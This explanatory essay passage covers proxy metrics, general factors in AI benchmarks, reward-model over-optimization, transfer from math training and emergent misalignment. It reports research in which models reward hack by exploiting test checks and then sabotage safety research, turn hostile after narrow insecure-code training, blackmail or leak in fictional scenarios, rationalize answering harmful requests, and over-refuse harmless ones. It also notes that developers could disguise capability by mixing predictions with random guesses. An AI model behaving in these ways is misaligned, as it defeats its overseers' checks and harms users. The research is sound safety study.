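A company that relied on the smaller tests would conclude that more clicks lead to more purchases. Running more tests of the same size would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. If the noise in the two metrics were uncorrelated, the slope would shrink toward zero but keep its sign.

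A company can estimate the covariance across users very accurately from its whole user base, so it can subtract the last term of the formula and correct the variance in the same way. It can also compare the effect on the proxy among some users with the effect on the outcome among different users in the same test, because chance differences in one group are independent of those in the other. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead fit a statistical model that separates true effects from noise. In their simulated example, true effects with a correlation of 0.2 produce measured effects with a correlation of 0.53.

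The problem appears in real data too. Bibaut and colleagues, all at Netflix, examined 96 comparisons from the company's experiments. With only one million users per experiment, the slope between a short-term metric and a long-term one was about 50% larger than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%. They also tested a second correction, which was more precise than subtraction in simulations where product changes affected the outcome only through the proxies. It was badly biased when the changes also affected the outcome in other ways. Subtraction still recovered the effect of the proxy in that case, as long as those other effects were unrelated to the effects on the proxies.

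### Interventions unlike the earlier ones

All these methods assume that the next intervention resembles the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues formalize this by assuming that the true effects in every experiment, old or new, come from the same distribution. They found no strong evidence against this in their own data, but they call it a strong assumption that doesn't suit every application.

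Torcetrapib shows how a prediction based on a stand-in can fail. The relation between LDL and vascular events was one of the best established in medicine, and it implied that torcetrapib, which lowered LDL, would prevent heart attacks. But that relation came from drugs without torcetrapib's other effects. More statin trials would have made the estimate more precise but no more relevant to torcetrapib.

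Optimizing the proxy can also change which interventions people try. Suppose a company's past product changes mostly improved its recommendations, and each extra unit of clicks they produced added 0.5 to long-term use. The company then starts to reward its teams for clicks, and they discover misleading headlines, which reduce long-term use by 0.3 for each unit of clicks they add. If half of the new clicks come from headlines, each new unit adds only 0.1 on average, although the estimate from the old experiments is still 0.5. If more than five-eighths come from headlines, long-term use falls. The company can find this out only by continuing to measure long-term use in some new experiments, preferably including those with unusually large gains in clicks.

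## Comparisons across AI models: is general competence a shared cause?

Nobody assigns competence to AI models at random, as technology companies do with changes to a website, so researchers compare existing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at coding and science questions too. If one general competence causes all these results, a developer who raises it to get a better mathematics score will also improve abilities that nobody scored. It is much less clear whether this extends to safety.

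### How factor analysis finds a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among many test scores. Suppose a large number of models take tests in mathematics, coding and science, and we express each score in standard deviations from the average. The one-factor model is

score on a test = loading × g + e

Here g is the general factor, with a variance of 1. The loading is how strongly a test reflects g, and e is everything specific to that test. If g and the three e terms are unrelated to one another, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

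Let the correlations be 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.63 between mathematics and science, and 0.56 between coding and science. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the loadings of coding and science, which leaves the square of the mathematics loading:

0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

The loading for mathematics is therefore 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for science. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, which averages 65% here. Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so this example hardly tests the model. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the data can contradict the model.

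Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. In this example the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, rather than 65%, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods therefore aren't directly comparable. To decide how many dimensions are real, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding dimension in random data with the same number of models and tests.

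The same correlations can arise without any general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recalls the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's theory that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of abilities. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and that a mathematics test uses a random 81 of them, a coding test 64 and a science test 49. Mathematics and coding will share about 52 skills, which gives a correlation of 52/√(81 × 64), or 0.72. The correlation with science is 0.63 for mathematics and 0.56 for coding, as before. Factor analysis would therefore give the same g, but a developer who improved only the skills that are unique to the mathematics test would see no gain in coding or science.

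### How much of the variation is general

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The research organization Epoch AI compared only the order in which benchmarks ranked models, using a set of at least 15 benchmarks, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

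Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance. The second, which was of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at agentic tasks, where a model takes many steps with tools, from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were from OpenAI.

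Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found similar signs of specialization with a different method, which Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model one capability number C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicted scores with

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

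Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. These groups contained eight, seven and four models, so the decline could easily be chance, and Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Across all the models together, the first component still explains 93%.

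Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs between abilities. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must sum to about zero, and five such remainders with equal variances have an average correlation of −0.25 for any set of models. The remaining positive correlations, between competition mathematics and difficult science questions (0.59) and between simpler arithmetic problems and writing code (0.53), are more informative.

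### Release date and scale

Part of the general factor exists because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose two abilities are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that both averages are 30 points higher in a later year. If we pool equal numbers of models from the two years, the correlation is 0.69. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more highly for this reason when their results span a wide range of release dates.

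To remove this effect, Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each of the five benchmarks, using 19 models. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark therefore usually scored above it on the others. The adjustment may remove too much, because if scores rose over time due to improving general competence, subtracting the trend also removes real differences in competence.

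In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that standard factor analysis of AI benchmarks extracts a dominant factor that is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect benchmark scores. This model fitted the data better, and the dominant factor disappeared.

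If Kearns is right, the shared cause still exists, but it is the number of parameters and the data and computation that go with them. A developer who improves a mathematics score by training a larger model would then expect other abilities to improve too. Adding mathematics problems to the training data could also raise the score, but it changes something other than the shared cause, so the correlation across models is of little use for predicting what will happen to other abilities.

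*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want versatile models. The post treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, optimizing one score would do little to improve other abilities, even though all the scores kept rising together.

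### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the first principal component of results on 12 benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with higher benchmark scores meaning safer models. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

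Correlations with capability ranged from strongly positive to negative. Researchers often assess alignment with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how much people prefer a model's answers. Scores on these benchmarks had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability, similar to the average correlation of 0.68 among capability benchmarks. The computation used in training predicted the preference scores equally well. Other safety benchmarks were uncorrelated with capability, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would be. Petrova and Burden (2026) note in *Pressure Reveals Character* that MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and unethical behavior in text-based games, had a negative correlation, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse.

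Ren and colleagues argue that a benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability probably measures capability and is of little use for tracking safety research. The same correlation is good news for someone who only wants helpful answers, if capability causes the improvement. But it is hard to know which quality a benchmark measures. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, correlates strongly with capability, perhaps because a model needs to know the truth to state it. Petrova and Burden report that MASK, a later benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, showed no correlation between honesty and capability. More capable models may therefore make fewer false statements without being any less likely to lie.

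A model can also look safe because it tries to do harm and fails. AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether models carry out harmful tasks with tools, counts such a model as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm. The one that scored as safest was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on difficult science questions. As models become more capable, their AgentHarm scores could get worse even if they are no more willing to cause harm. They would still be more dangerous to other people, but training a model to refuse is a very different remedy from keeping it incompetent.

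### Between developers and within them

Wang and colleagues also tested whether capability predicts safe behavior outside the benchmarks they audited. They measured capability as the average score on two tests, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science. They compared it with success at customer-service tasks, how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios, and how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. They later expanded the sample to 41 models from 12 organizations.

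| Rank correlation of capability with | First 20–21 models | All 40–41 models | Average within organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.60 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The last column is important because a correlation across all models mixes differences between companies with differences between the models of one company. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

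| Developer | Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 50 |
| A | 2 | 40 | 45 |
| A | 3 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 2 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 3 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, capability and safety have a correlation of 0.72. Within each company the correlation is −1, because every more capable model is less safe. Developer B might have more money and spend it on both capability research and safety training. Money would then be a shared cause, but at the level of the company rather than the individual model. If B made its next model more capable without spending more on safety, the correlation within the company would be a better predictor of the result than the correlation across all six models.

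Wang and colleagues' average correlations between capability and safety within organizations are close to zero, with positive correlations in some organizations and negative ones in others. The averages cover only six organizations, some with as few as four models. With four models, two unrelated qualities will have a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher by chance one time in six, and of −0.8 or lower equally often. The results show no sign of a strong, consistent link between capability and safety, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

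Developers' choices seem to matter a great deal. Among models with similar capability scores, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

Comparisons within a company can also mislead, because its newest model usually has both the most capability and the most recent safety training. A positive correlation between capability and safety could therefore reflect two separate improvements that arrived in the same release. A cleaner comparison would use models of different sizes that a developer released together, with the same data and safety training, because differences between them would come mainly from scale.

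### One kind of safety or several

Another way to look for a shared cause is to check whether safety-related qualities at least rise and fall together. Two analyses from 2026 had different results.

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios that covered 37 behaviors, such as flattering users, protecting privacy and accepting correction. They found that 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive. The first principal component accounted for 60% of the variance and the second for 8%, and they interpret the first as a general factor of alignment. Only self-preservation had a negative loading on this factor, and at −0.11 it was nearly unrelated to the other behaviors. Among the 19 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation between the alignment factor and capability was 0.72, so capability could account for about half of the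 variance in the alignment factor.

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77%. They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01.

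Refusal strictness is a shared cause that can make spillover harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on those two benchmarks had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. If a model refuses any request whose apparent risk exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold makes it refuse more requests of both kinds. Teaching the model to judge risk more accurately could improve both results, but the correlations suggest that existing models differ more in their thresholds than in their judgment.

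### Why the studies disagree

The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the disagreement. Rivera and colleagues included a test on which caution lowers the score, which by itself makes a single safety factor less likely to appear. The same models' scores would look more unified if every test rewarded caution.

Benchmarks with the same label may also measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks for technical reasons. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, as we would expect if a general factor dominates capability. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly. On one well-known bias test, the accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks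 than with other bias benchmarks. A question on this test might describe a situation and ask which of two people is strong when the text gives no indication. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reading.

How closely a benchmark tracks general competence also depends on how it is scored. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Models' official scores correlated with their general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of harmless records they correctly called harmless correlated with it at only 0.16. A model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score.

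A single AI judge can create a general factor even when the behaviors it scores are unrelated. Suppose it scores 37 such behaviors but raises or lowers all of a model's scores by the same amount, perhaps because of the model's writing style. If these shifts vary as much across models as the behaviors do, every pair of scores will have a correlation of 0.5, and the first component will account for 51% of the variance. Petrova and Burden's scores came mainly from one judge, Claude Opus 4.5. They checked it against human ratings of 50 scenarios and found a correlation of 0.84, which makes it unlikely that the scores mostly reflect such shifts. But style can sway people too, and the human raters and the judge often gave different reasons for the same score. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if an AI model scored both than if both were described as measuring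 the same concept.

The choice of models matters most when there are few of them. Wang and colleagues initially found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Petrova and Burden have more models, but still fewer than the behaviors they measure. They acknowledge that their general factor may reflect developers who train for many kinds of good behavior at once. In that case, improving one behavior on its own might not improve the others.

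### Pretraining loss

Language-model developers have optimized pretraining loss more heavily than any other measure. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options.

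Many abilities that nobody trained for separately have improved as loss has fallen. Kearns describes how researchers recast tasks such as translation and summarization as text prediction, then found that larger models trained on internet text got better at all of them. Loss also seems to be more than a proxy for scale. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia et al., 2022) reported that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, predicted the behavior of language models better than their size or training compute did.

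What a model learns in order to predict text lowers its loss and also helps with other tasks, so in a causal diagram it is a shared cause of both. The loss itself is only a score and doesn't cause these abilities. The spillover is broad partly because internet text contains arguments, proofs, recipes and computer programs, so the loss already covers a little of almost everything people write about. Rewarding a school for mathematics alone uses a much narrower measure.

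A broad measure can still give little weight to what people care about. If one token in 10,000 depends on understanding a particular law, a model that cuts its loss on those tokens by 2 lowers its average loss by 0.0002. The loss also doesn't measure how a model will use what it knows. Better predictions of fraudulent emails lower the loss, as do better predictions of honest ones.

A model may also have seen the test text in training and memorized it. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes them as calling the company's own code a very good test because it is not publicly available.

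Perplexity would be a much less reliable measure for setting a limit on the capability of AI models. Such a limit would give developers a reason to increase capability in ways that don't lower perplexity, such as reinforcement learning on particular tasks, and this would weaken the relation between the two. Developers could also disguise a model's capability by mixing its predictions half and half with random guesses, which would roughly double its perplexity without changing which token it ranks first. The historical relation between perplexity and capability comes from developers who were trying to lower perplexity, so it may not hold once they have a reason to keep it high.

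### Telling a cause from a summary

A general factor in AI capabilities is well established as a statistical regularity. Krakauer distinguishes this from a general factor as a cause, which would be something inside the models that raises many scores at once and that developers can change.

Training on the test can help separate the two. In the example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a developer might train a model on problems like those in the mathematics test until its score rises by 0.9 standard deviations. If the training raised g by 1, the coding score should rise by 0.8 and the science score by 0.7. If it taught only what is specific to the mathematics test, neither score should change. An analyst who relied on the correlation of 0.72 would predict a rise of 0.65 in coding, which is wrong in both cases. Researchers can look for these patterns directly by training models on one task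 and testing them on others.

Practice for the tests can also distort comparisons between models. A newer model may lead on several benchmarks because its developer included questions similar to theirs in the training data. Researchers can check this by first giving every model the same amount of practice. If the newer model's lead disappears, it probably came from preparation for the tests, but if the lead remains, a difference in competence is more likely.

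*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests another check, which is to see whether an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for follows the general factor. The post adds that outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this check when they adapted three psychological tests of reasoning, working memory and flexibility for 10 AI models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which fits a broad shared competence. But for one part, a test of visual pattern puzzles, the correlation was only 0.09, and with 10 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

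## Training experiments: optimizing one target in an AI model and testing the rest

Models on a leaderboard differ in size, data and developer, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of optimizing one score. In a training experiment, researchers copy a model, train the copy on a single target, and give both versions the same tests, including tests of qualities the copy wasn't trained on. They also know exactly what the training rewarded and can measure how much it changed the model.

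### How long the true reward follows a reward model

Developers who use RLHF optimize a reward model's score, but they care about whether people prefer the answers. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They optimized a language model against proxy reward models and tracked its gold reward, which at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and then declined as the divergence grew.

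Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data behind the proxy, but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, gold rewards are normally distributed across possible answers with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed and n is the number of comparisons in the preference data, then

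gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pn)))

Both limits come from the statistics of choosing the best of a sample. The best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average when N is large, and keeping the best of N answers moves the model by a KL divergence of about log N − 1. A divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, so quadrupling the divergence only doubles that limit. The other limit comes from the data, because n comparisons involve at most 2n answers, of which about 2pn are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so a developer can do no better than choose the best of those 2pn.

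Suppose 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.3 standard deviations, however hard the developer optimizes. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should set the budget K close to log(pn), because a smaller budget wastes some of the information in the data and a larger one risks over-optimization. In best-of-N selection, N can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gains Aouad and colleagues can guarantee suggest a more cautious rule, in which N grows with the square root of that number.

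The theorem explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. If a reward model gave every answer its correct expected gold reward, based on the available comparisons, more optimization would eventually stop raising the average gold reward but would never lower it. A decline requires systematic errors in the reward model's scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how these arise. Strong optimization pushes a model toward kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length come to dominate the score, a problem known as extremal Goodhart.

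To test their rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on n comparisons, with n ranging from 600 to 300,000, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. A curve based on log n explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root, although the square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the preference labels.

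These experiments reweighted one model's existing answers and did not retrain it. The gold model is also an imperfect measure, so people's real satisfaction could peak earlier.

### Mathematics training and other skills

Mathematics problems avoid some of these difficulties because a program can check the final answer. But as Wang and colleagues point out, this check can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

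In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models that get better at mathematics also get better at other things. They first compared more than 20 public models, then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to reproduce a larger model's correct solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempted the problems itself, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer.

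| Average score on four tests | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

RL also improved performance on average in both of the other groups, while SFT badly damaged skills that need little reasoning. The SFT model's apparent gain in other reasoning comes almost entirely from one planning test, on which the original model scored only 10.7. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6 to 37.5 after SFT and to 46.2 after RL.

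Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changed the model. On an instruction-following test, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.283 for one SFT version and 0.019 for the RL version. In a resignation email, the RL model's word choices differed from the original model's likely choices at 14 tokens, compared with 158 for an SFT model. Many of those 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical reasoning.

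The covariance rule may explain why RL changes untargeted properties less than SFT does. RL mostly selects among answers the model could already give, so properties unrelated to correctness should hardly change. SFT trains the model to copy everything about its teacher's answers, including habits unrelated to correctness.

### How much of the transfer is real

Some of these gains may come from better formatting. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics with RL. Its average on 12 general reasoning tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8, but three tests account for about eight of those ten points. One of the three is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where random guessing would score about 10. The model's score on it rose from 9.2 to 45.7, and one SFT version scored 1.1. Scores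 as low as 9.2 and 1.1 suggest that the scoring program often couldn't find an answer to mark, not that the model knew almost nothing.

A habit of ending with a clearly marked answer is a shared cause of high scores on many tests, but it is not what people usually mean by better reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also reports results on school mathematics problems that were not part of the training, where the original model already formatted its answers correctly. That model got 83% of the problems right, compared with 82% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after further training with reinforcement learning. This gain is much smaller than the ones above, but formatting is unlikely to explain it.

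Other experiments from 2026 suggest that Huan and colleagues' SFT model did badly partly because of how they trained it. Hou and colleagues noticed that in comparisons of this kind, SFT usually uses one correct solution per problem, while RL uses several attempts. When they trained a model with SFT on as many solutions as RL had used attempts, about 138,000 in total, it did about as well as the RL model on general reasoning. SFT on the best mixture of solutions did better than RL. However, 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT was partly copying the results of RL.

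Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that the length of training matters too. After one pass through 20,480 worked solutions, their model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other tests and become worse on others. Over eight passes, scores on many of the other tests fell and then recovered to above their starting level. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. A researcher who stopped early would have reported that training on mathematics harmed other abilities. The same training brought little or no benefit to a version of the model with 1.7 billion parameters.

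### Which skills travel, and in which direction

Training an AI model on one skill improves other skills unevenly. If a single general factor were behind them all, training that raised it would help on every test. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports experiments with a four-billion-parameter model and four kinds of problem. Training on any of the four improved mathematics, but logic and puzzle skills barely improved unless the training included problems of the same kind. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives conservative estimates of accuracy for models trained in one domain and tested in another. Nine of the 12 pairings improved on the original model. Mathematics training helped in every other domain, while training in the other domains often had neutral or negative effects.

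Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's scores rose while the other's fell. The training target alone therefore doesn't determine whether performance on other tasks improves or declines.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a model in which an AI system first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more common and keeps their relative frequencies the same. In the limiting case, it eliminates all the others. Suppose that before training, the system would choose strategy A for a new type of problem 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Only A and C work on the training problems, so RL eliminates B and raises A to 71% and C to 29%. If only C solves the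 new problem, the system's chance of choosing a strategy that works rises from 20% to 29%. If only B solves it, the chance falls from 30% to zero. The new problem can be equally similar to the training problems in both cases. Similarity determines how strongly the change in strategy carries over, but whether the change helps depends on which strategy solves the new problem.

Some of the evidence for this account is direct. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training and found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or just rare in the original model.

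Ren and colleagues provide the clearest example of a strategy that transfers to other tasks. They trained a model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The game requires almost no mathematical knowledge, but the solutions are full of trial and error, checking and backtracking. The model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. Its instruction-following score fell slightly, from 64.2% to 61.3%.

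The same habits can also make models less safe. Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems with long reasoning substantially increased the rate at which all three models they tested answered harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning increased the rate much less. The models trained on long reasoning often produced a rationale for answering, such as that the request had an educational purpose. Such rationales appeared in 67% of their responses, compared with 31% after training without the long reasoning and 6% before either kind of training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist when they met obstacles, and that a rule against helping became another obstacle. Persistence would then be a shared cause that improves performance in science but reduces safety.

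### When narrow bad training spreads

In the best-known case of harmful spillover in AI training, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it did so in about 20% of attempts, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

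In another experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The same flawed code then did not make the model hostile, so the code by itself couldn't explain the original hostility. The model apparently became hostile because the original examples showed the kind of assistant that would write such code without being asked.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for that character inside the models. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognizable theme. One feature, which the paper calls a "toxic persona", had an especially strong influence on emergent misalignment. The researchers made a model more misaligned by adding to this pattern while the model was running, and less misaligned by subtracting from it. They also found emergent misalignment after training in domains other than code,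 after RL, and in models that had never had safety training.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models acquire the bad character in pretraining and that narrow training only brings it out.

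### Why these are causal tests

Steering the toxic feature is a better test of whether it causes the unrelated behaviors than observing that it grows stronger during bad training. Training changes many things in a model at once, so the stronger feature could be another symptom. In steering, researchers alter only the proposed shared cause, after training has ended and with the training target unchanged. If unrelated behaviors then change together, the feature, or something that moves with it, affects them all.

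In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied models that had learned during RL to reward hack by exploiting flaws in the automatic checks on programming tasks. These models also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the researchers repeated the training with an added instruction that such exploits were acceptable, the models still exploited the checks almost every time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%.

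The training rewarded the same exploits with or without permission, and the models learned them equally well, so if exploiting the checks led directly to sabotage, permission should have made no difference. Permission changed what the exploits implied about the model's character, because a model that cheats against its developers' wishes is a different kind of assistant from one that does as it was told. Secretly insecure code differs from insecure code written for a security class in the same way.

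Neither kind of test shows exactly what the shared cause is. Strongly altering a model's internal activity might disrupt the model in general, and a feature that researchers find by studying misaligned models might be a result of the damage rather than its source. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses both concerns by identifying a small group of internal directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing changes along them with changes along random directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, in which harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct instead of moving the model toward a bad character. The paper suggests training a model on harmful data while preserving that ability. If the misalignment still spreads, the loss of that ability can't be the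 whole explanation.

Misalignment also spreads less uniformly than a single cause would suggest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varies considerably from question to question. A model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so the pattern seems to depend partly on the original model.

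### A shared cause sets the breadth, not the sign

The factor model used earlier for test scores explains how one character can spread both harm and benefit. Let C be good character, and let each behavior have a loading, which is the amount it changes when C rises by 1. If training changes the measured target M only through C, then

change in Q = (loading of Q / loading of M) × change in M

Suppose C has a loading of 0.8 on honesty, 0.6 on respect for privacy and 0.4 on writing secure code. Training that raises secure coding by 0.2 through C also raises honesty by 0.4 and respect for privacy by 0.3. If the target is instead insecure code, with a loading of −0.4, the same gain of 0.2 lowers honesty by 0.4 and respect for privacy by 0.3.

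The same behaviors change in both cases, and the changes are the same size. A developer who knows that a shared cause exists can therefore predict which qualities will change, but needs to know the signs of the loadings to predict whether they will improve. The signs can also be mixed, as they seem to be for the persistence that Ren and colleagues' models learned.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on a small amount of benign data could reverse emergent misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. So narrow good training can also have broad effects, at least in a model that narrow bad training has recently changed. It may be harder to improve a model that already behaves fairly well.

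### Teaching reasons and teaching cases

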